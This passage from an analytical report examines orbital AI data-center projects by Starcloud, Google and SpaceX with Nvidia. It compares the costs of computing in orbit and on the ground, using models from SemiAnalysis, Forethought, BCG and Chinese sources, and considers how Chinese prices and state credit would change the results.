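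Starcloud's other announced projects are still plans. The two satellites booked for 2027 would run inference for customers that include US government agencies. Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, reports a further test planned around the Moon in 2028. The full constellation would need satellites of about 230 kilowatts each, nearly 30 times as powerful as the 2027 pair. Investors remain keen, and Jewett (2026), in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*, reports that the August funding round more than doubled the company's value in five months. Part of the money is for future launches. Dina considers these the hard part because Starcloud has not secured them and Falcon 9 is due to retire in 2028.

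**Google** launched its first Suncatcher satellite on a Falcon 9 on October 1, 2026. It had originally planned to launch two satellites that would fly in tandem, but it sent one ahead to test the chips and will try the link between satellites with two more in 2027. The first satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Travis Beals, who leads the project, called it "a very minimal test", according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). At the end of October, Rojas had no results from orbit to report.

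In this design, the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to stop and cool. A small satellite can briefly produce more heat than its radiator can shed because its metal absorbs the excess. Fifteen minutes at one kilowatt releases enough heat to warm 50 kilograms of aluminum by 20 °C. If the chips ran once per orbit, they would work about 15 percent of the time. Chenguang-1 could have the same limitation, so its 6-kilowatt maximum is hard to interpret without a figure for sustained power. Beals also said that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite.

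**SpaceX** has permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, which it calls Starmind, but hasn't launched any. The first design is AI1. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, the computer for these satellites. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a system with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists 32 ordinary processors and reports that the whole system is about a third the size of the equivalent rack on the ground. Nvidia may also offer it for other companies' satellites, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

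The published numbers are consistent. At 1,800 watts each, 72 Rubin GPUs draw about 130 kilowatts, which leaves 20 of AI1's 150 kilowatts for everything else. That is a much smaller allowance than the 25 percent overhead in Turyshev's model, so the GPUs may have to run below full power.

Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* puts the first launch in late 2027. SpaceX plans to use Starship, so a delay to the rocket would also delay the satellite. If that single satellite works, it will have 25 times the power of Chenguang-1 and three-quarters of the power that Orbital Chenguang plans for its entire first constellation.

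## When would computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

Computing in orbit now costs about 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as on the ground. The most detailed estimates of when the costs will be equal range from about 2030 to 2040, and one consultancy does not expect parity within a decade. Free sunlight helps little, because electricity makes up only 5 to 8 percent of the cost of an AI data center on the ground. To reach parity, companies would need cheaper launches, lighter and cheaper satellites, and more reliable chips, all at about the same time.

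### Spreading the cost over the work done

A satellite wears out much sooner than a building, so comparing their purchase prices would be misleading. The usual method turns each purchase into a yearly payment, like a mortgage:

yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years the purchase lasts. At 10 percent interest, $1 million of equipment that lasts 5 years costs about $264,000 a year, while a $1 million building that lasts 15 years costs about $131,000. Dividing by the computing delivered gives the cost of one chip for one hour:

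cost per chip-hour = (yearly payments + yearly running costs) / (8,760 × share of hours the chip works)

Turyshev also multiplies the result by his penalty for satellites that fail early. Over five years, that penalty is 27 percent if a tenth of the satellites fail each year and 58 percent if a fifth do.

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis apply this kind of calculation to 16 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, bought in 2026 and drawing 30.5 kilowatts. The servers and networking cost about $980,000 whether they are in orbit or on the ground. The satellite and its launch add $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for the launch. On the ground, a share of a building with its power and cooling equipment adds $382,000.

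The study assumes that the satellite lasts 5 years and the building 15. It also assumes an annual cost of capital of 15 percent for orbit, compared with 10.3 percent on the ground, because investors want a higher return from an untried technology.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Running costs | $0.21 | $0.36 |
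| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total after spares and interruptions | $2.49 | $10.91 |

The last row adds spare GPUs both in orbit and on the ground, plus a 5 percent loss of working time to radiation in orbit. With these included, computing in orbit costs 4.4 times as much as on the ground. A billion tokens from the language model DeepSeek R1 would then cost $590 from orbit and $135 from the ground.

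### What free sunlight can save

Electricity for one GPU in this example costs about $0.18 an hour on the ground, or just under 8 percent of the total. This assumes 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, an average load of 80 percent, a PUE of 1.35 and a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Other estimates are similar. Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt data center at $0.6 billion a year. Over five years, that is 5 to 8 percent of the cost of building and running it. Caijing magazine's *太空算力成为下一代基础设施，中美差距有多大？* (2026) reports that Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, gave shareholders a figure of about 7 percent in June 2026 when he argued against orbital data centers. Although SoftBank invests heavily in data centers on the ground, Son's figure is consistent with Van Berkel's estimate.

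In the B300 example, computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground only if ground electricity cost about $4 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 46 times the assumed price.

Computing in orbit also avoids the cost of the building and its technicians. Including electricity, the avoidable costs total $0.57 per GPU-hour, while the satellite, launch and operations needed instead cost $6.65.

Computing in orbit would cost more than on the ground today even if the satellite and its launch were free. The servers alone cost $2.00 an hour in orbit, and spares and interruptions raise that to $2.53, slightly more than the full cost on the ground. For orbit to cost less, launches would have to get cheaper and either hardware more reliable or financing cheaper.

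### Changing one input at a time

The next table recalculates the B300 example with one improvement at a time. The launch bill implies a satellite of about one tonne, or 33 kilograms per kilowatt, at the study's current launch price of roughly $1,600 per kilogram. At that mass, the satellite costs about $1,500 per kilogram to build.

| Input | Original value | New value | Orbit, per GPU-hour | Compared with ground |
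|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | $10.91 | 4.4 times |
| Launch price | $1,600 per kg | $200 per kg | $7.32 | 2.9 times |
| Mass per kilowatt | 33 kg | 16.5 kg | $6.95 | 2.8 times |
| Price of building the satellite | $1,500 per kg | $150 per kg | $7.47 | 3.0 times |
| Satellite lifetime | 5 years | 10 years, with new chips after 5 | $8.36 | 3.4 times |
| Spares and interruptions | 20% spares, 5% lost time | Same as on the ground | $9.08 | 3.6 times |
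| Interest rate | 15% | 10.3% | $9.87 | 4.0 times |
| All six together | – | – | $2.47 | 1.0 times |

Halving the satellite's mass helps most because it halves the cost of both building and launching it. In practice the saving would be smaller, since lighter materials usually cost more per kilogram.

All six changes together would make computing in orbit cost almost exactly the same as on the ground, but no single change comes close. This result understates the cost of orbit because it leaves out the cost of delivering new chips after five years and the robots needed to install them.

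### Why the estimates differ

Forethought is more optimistic, mainly because it considers a future in which SpaceX's Starship flies cheaply. It compares the cost of one gigawatt over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case.

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
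| Ground, own solar power with batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, lighter hardware | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, much lighter hardware | $30.3 billion |

In this comparison, computing in orbit costs about the same as on the ground when launch costs around $100 per kilogram. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume mass cuts of 17 and 54 percent. The study's radiators would weigh about 3 to 6 kilograms per kilowatt of heat, compared with 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing in Turyshev's budget. Nobody has flown radiators that light on this scale. If radiators stayed as heavy per kilowatt of heat as those on the International Space Station, the $100 case would cost $3.5 billion more, and the grid-connected center would once again be the cheaper option.

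How the estimates treat failed chips matters just as much. Forethought counts only the satellite hardware that dead chips waste as a cost of orbit, reasoning that an operator on the ground has to buy the same replacement chips. Nishball and colleagues also count extra chips as a cost of orbit. Applying their allowances to the chips in both places raises the cost of the $100 case to about $41.7 billion and that of the grid-connected center to $38.9 billion, so orbit is no longer cheaper.

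Turyshev calculates the most a satellite could cost to build and launch before computing in orbit became more expensive than on the ground. His limit of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, counts only purchase prices. Including the longer life of the data center building lowers the limit, while including the electricity bill raises it. With the lifetimes and electricity price from the B300 example, and 10.3 percent interest for both orbit and ground, the limit becomes about $210 to $590 per kilogram. The B300 satellite costs about $3,100 per kilogram to build and launch.

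Spending on communications and operations lowers the limit further, by $25 per kilogram for every $1,000 per kilowatt. In one of his examples, dedicated ground stations cost $10,000 per kilowatt, which is enough to reduce the $250 limit to zero.

Van Berkel considers launch affordable, at $2 billion for a gigawatt. But that estimate depends on Elon Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, and it excludes the cost of building the satellites.

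His ground figures also leave more room for savings in orbit. Computing hardware makes up only 35 to 40 percent of his construction cost, compared with about 72 percent in the B300 example, so a larger share goes to the buildings, power and cooling that a satellite could replace.

The consulting firm BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, a smaller gap, but does not expect the gap to close. BCG's launch cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, at $1,500 per kilogram, implies a launch mass of only 20 kilograms per kilowatt. That is half of Turyshev's figure, which helps explain the smaller gap. If launch prices fell by two-thirds and satellites weighed half as much, orbit would still cost 1.5 times as much as the ground if 10 percent of satellites failed, or 1.8 times if 30 percent did. In BCG's most favorable case, orbit costs 1.1 times as much.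 BCG publishes less of its model than the other studies do, so its totals deserve less weight, but its results show how strongly failures affect the cost.

### Two years, fifteen years or never

| Forecast | Made in | Expected parity |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | October 2025 | Orbit cheapest by 2027–2028 |
| Orbital Chenguang's parent institute | November 2025 | 2028–2030 |
| Forethought | May 2026 | 2029–2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
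| Nishball and colleagues, "Elon Musk" case | June 2026 | Close to parity in the early 2030s |
| Song Zhengji, Beijing Institute of Spacecraft System Engineering | April 2026 | About 2036 |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case | June 2026 | About 2040 |
| People's Daily | April 2026 | By about 2041 |
| BCG | August 2026 | Not within ten years |

Musk's forecast depends on very light satellites that need no maintenance. At his figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the B300 example would cost about $4.30 per GPU-hour, 1.7 times the ground price. Without any running costs, failures or interruptions, it would cost $3.05. To get below the ground price, he would also need much cheaper satellites, which SpaceX's mass production might deliver.

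Musk first predicted in October 2025 that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years, and Zhou reported a forecast of 36 months the following April. Caijing reports that SpaceX aims to be deploying a gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 and to sell services in 2028. Its first computing satellite is not due until late 2027, which would leave the company about a year to bring the cost down that far.

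The estimate in People's Daily is much more cautious and is close to SemiAnalysis's base case. Chinascope's summary gives no launch price, satellite mass or interest rate for the estimate, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

SemiAnalysis's dates are optimistic. Nishball and colleagues call both their scenarios "upside cases" and assume that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems by about 2040. They expect computing in orbit to cost only about 30 percent more than on the ground by the early 2030s. In their "Elon Musk" case, the costs become equal sooner, partly because data centers on the ground become harder and more expensive to build. A Chinese company could not count on that happening while China keeps adding power plants and data centers quickly.

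### With Chinese prices

No Chinese institution appears to have published a full cost model for orbital data centers. Chinese experts have given dates for cost parity, a target launch price and rough cost ratios, but outsiders can't check the assumptions behind them. The best available test is to replace the American prices in the B300 example with Chinese ones where those are known.

**Cheaper electricity** lowers the cost of computing on the ground. At 0.19 yuan (2.8 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the lowest price for solar power in western China, the cost falls from $2.49 to about $2.36 per GPU-hour. Electricity is then less than 3 percent of the total, so free power in orbit is a smaller advantage.

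Launch is probably more expensive in China for now. If the country's next reusable rockets meet their target of 20,000 yuan per kilogram, computing in orbit would cost $14.42 per GPU-hour, about six times as much as on the ground in western China. In a July People's Daily article, Guo Liang, a chief engineer at CAICT, named launch capacity and cost first among the obstacles.

At a launch price of 2,000 yuan per kilogram, the threshold Zhou Qiushi gave Science and Technology Daily, computing in orbit would still cost $7.56, more than three times the price on the ground in China. His threshold can be right only if satellites also become much cheaper and lighter, and chips more reliable.

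**Satellites** are the most uncertain input. Xue Xiaobu puts the price of a traditional one-tonne communications satellite at 200 million yuan. At that price, computing in orbit would cost more than $80 per GPU-hour. Such a satellite is not a realistic design for a data center, but the estimate shows how far prices have to fall. Xue hopes the price will eventually drop below 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) per satellite, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis already assumes for 2026. The July article says China has a complete supply chain, from solar panels to satellite platforms, and strong control over costs, but it gives no price for a computing satellite.

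**Less efficient chips** could widen the cost gap. If a Chinese chip needs twice the power for the same work, the operator needs twice as much building and electricity on the ground, which adds about $0.57 per GPU-hour. In orbit, doubling the satellite and launch adds $6.29. A cheaper chip doesn't close the gap, because it saves about as much on the ground as in orbit.

Chinese estimates of today's cost gap are larger than American ones. According to Caijing, the industry accepts that an orbital data center costs more than ten times as much to build as a ground one of the same size, which is close to Song's estimate. In the B300 example, the satellite and launch cost eight times as much as the ground infrastructure, but with chips included on both sides, the orbital total is only three times the ground total. The Chinese figures may leave out chips, or they may reflect more expensive satellites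 and launches.

### What state credit can change

Cheap state credit lowers the yearly payments on a satellite. This matters more for orbital data centers than for most businesses, because nearly all their costs come before any revenue. The next table shows the B300 example when both sides pay the same interest rate.

| Interest rate | Orbit, per GPU-hour | Ground, per GPU-hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
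| 15% | $10.91 | $2.81 | 3.9 |
| 10.3% | $9.87 | $2.49 | 4.0 |
| 3% | $8.36 | $2.05 | 4.1 |
| 0% | $7.79 | $1.89 | 4.1 |

Cutting the interest rate from 15 to 3 percent reduces the cost of computing in orbit by nearly a quarter. But the same banks can lend to ground data centers, and if they do, computing in orbit remains about four times as expensive. Low interest particularly reduces the cost of long-lived assets, such as a building that lasts 15 years. Even if orbital operators borrowed at zero interest while ground operators paid 10.3 percent, computing in orbit would cost 3.1 times as much as on the ground.

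Those rates also apply only if cheap financing covers the whole project. Nishball and colleagues assume that loans cover three-quarters of the cost of a ground data center and that shareholders expect a 20 percent return on the rest. If an orbital data center used the same mix, with loans at 3 percent, its average financing cost would be 7.25 percent, and computing in orbit would cost about $9.22 per GPU-hour.

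Credit can still bring cost parity closer indirectly by paying for factories and test flights before customers arrive, and larger production runs should reduce the price of satellites and rockets. It can also keep a company operating through years of losses. A state that wants orbital computing for strategic reasons may accept those losses indefinitely, but banks or taxpayers would then bear the extra cost.

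A loan would not make radiators lighter, prevent chip failures or increase the supply of advanced processors. If Orbital Chenguang could borrow the full $8.4 billion and buy at SemiAnalysis's prices, it could put about 63 megawatts of computers into orbit, with the cost of the chips included. The same money would build about 187 megawatts on the ground.

### Work that does not need parity

Turyshev weighs the value that onboard data processing adds to an observation satellite's mission against the extra mass and power it needs, not against the price of a ground data center. Yang reports that Liu Yaoqi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a conference audience about a possible business in which fishermen ask a satellite where to find tuna and the app's developer takes perhaps 10 percent as a fee. If the information is valuable enough, it matters little that computing it in orbit costs four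 times as much as on the ground.

Putting computers on communications satellites could also make sense before cost parity, because internet customers already cover part of the satellites' cost. Han Yinhe, who leads a space computing team at the same academy, told Caijing that if the backbone of the internet moves into orbit, computing will follow the data. The July article in People's Daily reports that new satellites for China's internet constellations generally reserve room for computing equipment, which gives China a possible way to do this. The operator would still have to pay for the extra solar panels and radiators, so sharing costs helps a small computer much more than one that makes up most of the satellite.

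BCG sees a much larger market and expects orbit to capture 10 to 15 percent of worldwide AI data center revenue by 2040, despite its higher cost. Part of that would come from governments that want to keep sensitive data off foreign networks, and some may well pay extra to do so. But the largest market BCG identifies is work that can tolerate a delay, such as translating documents in bulk. That tolerance makes the work possible in orbit, but also suitable for a data center in Inner Mongolia, where the computing would cost less.
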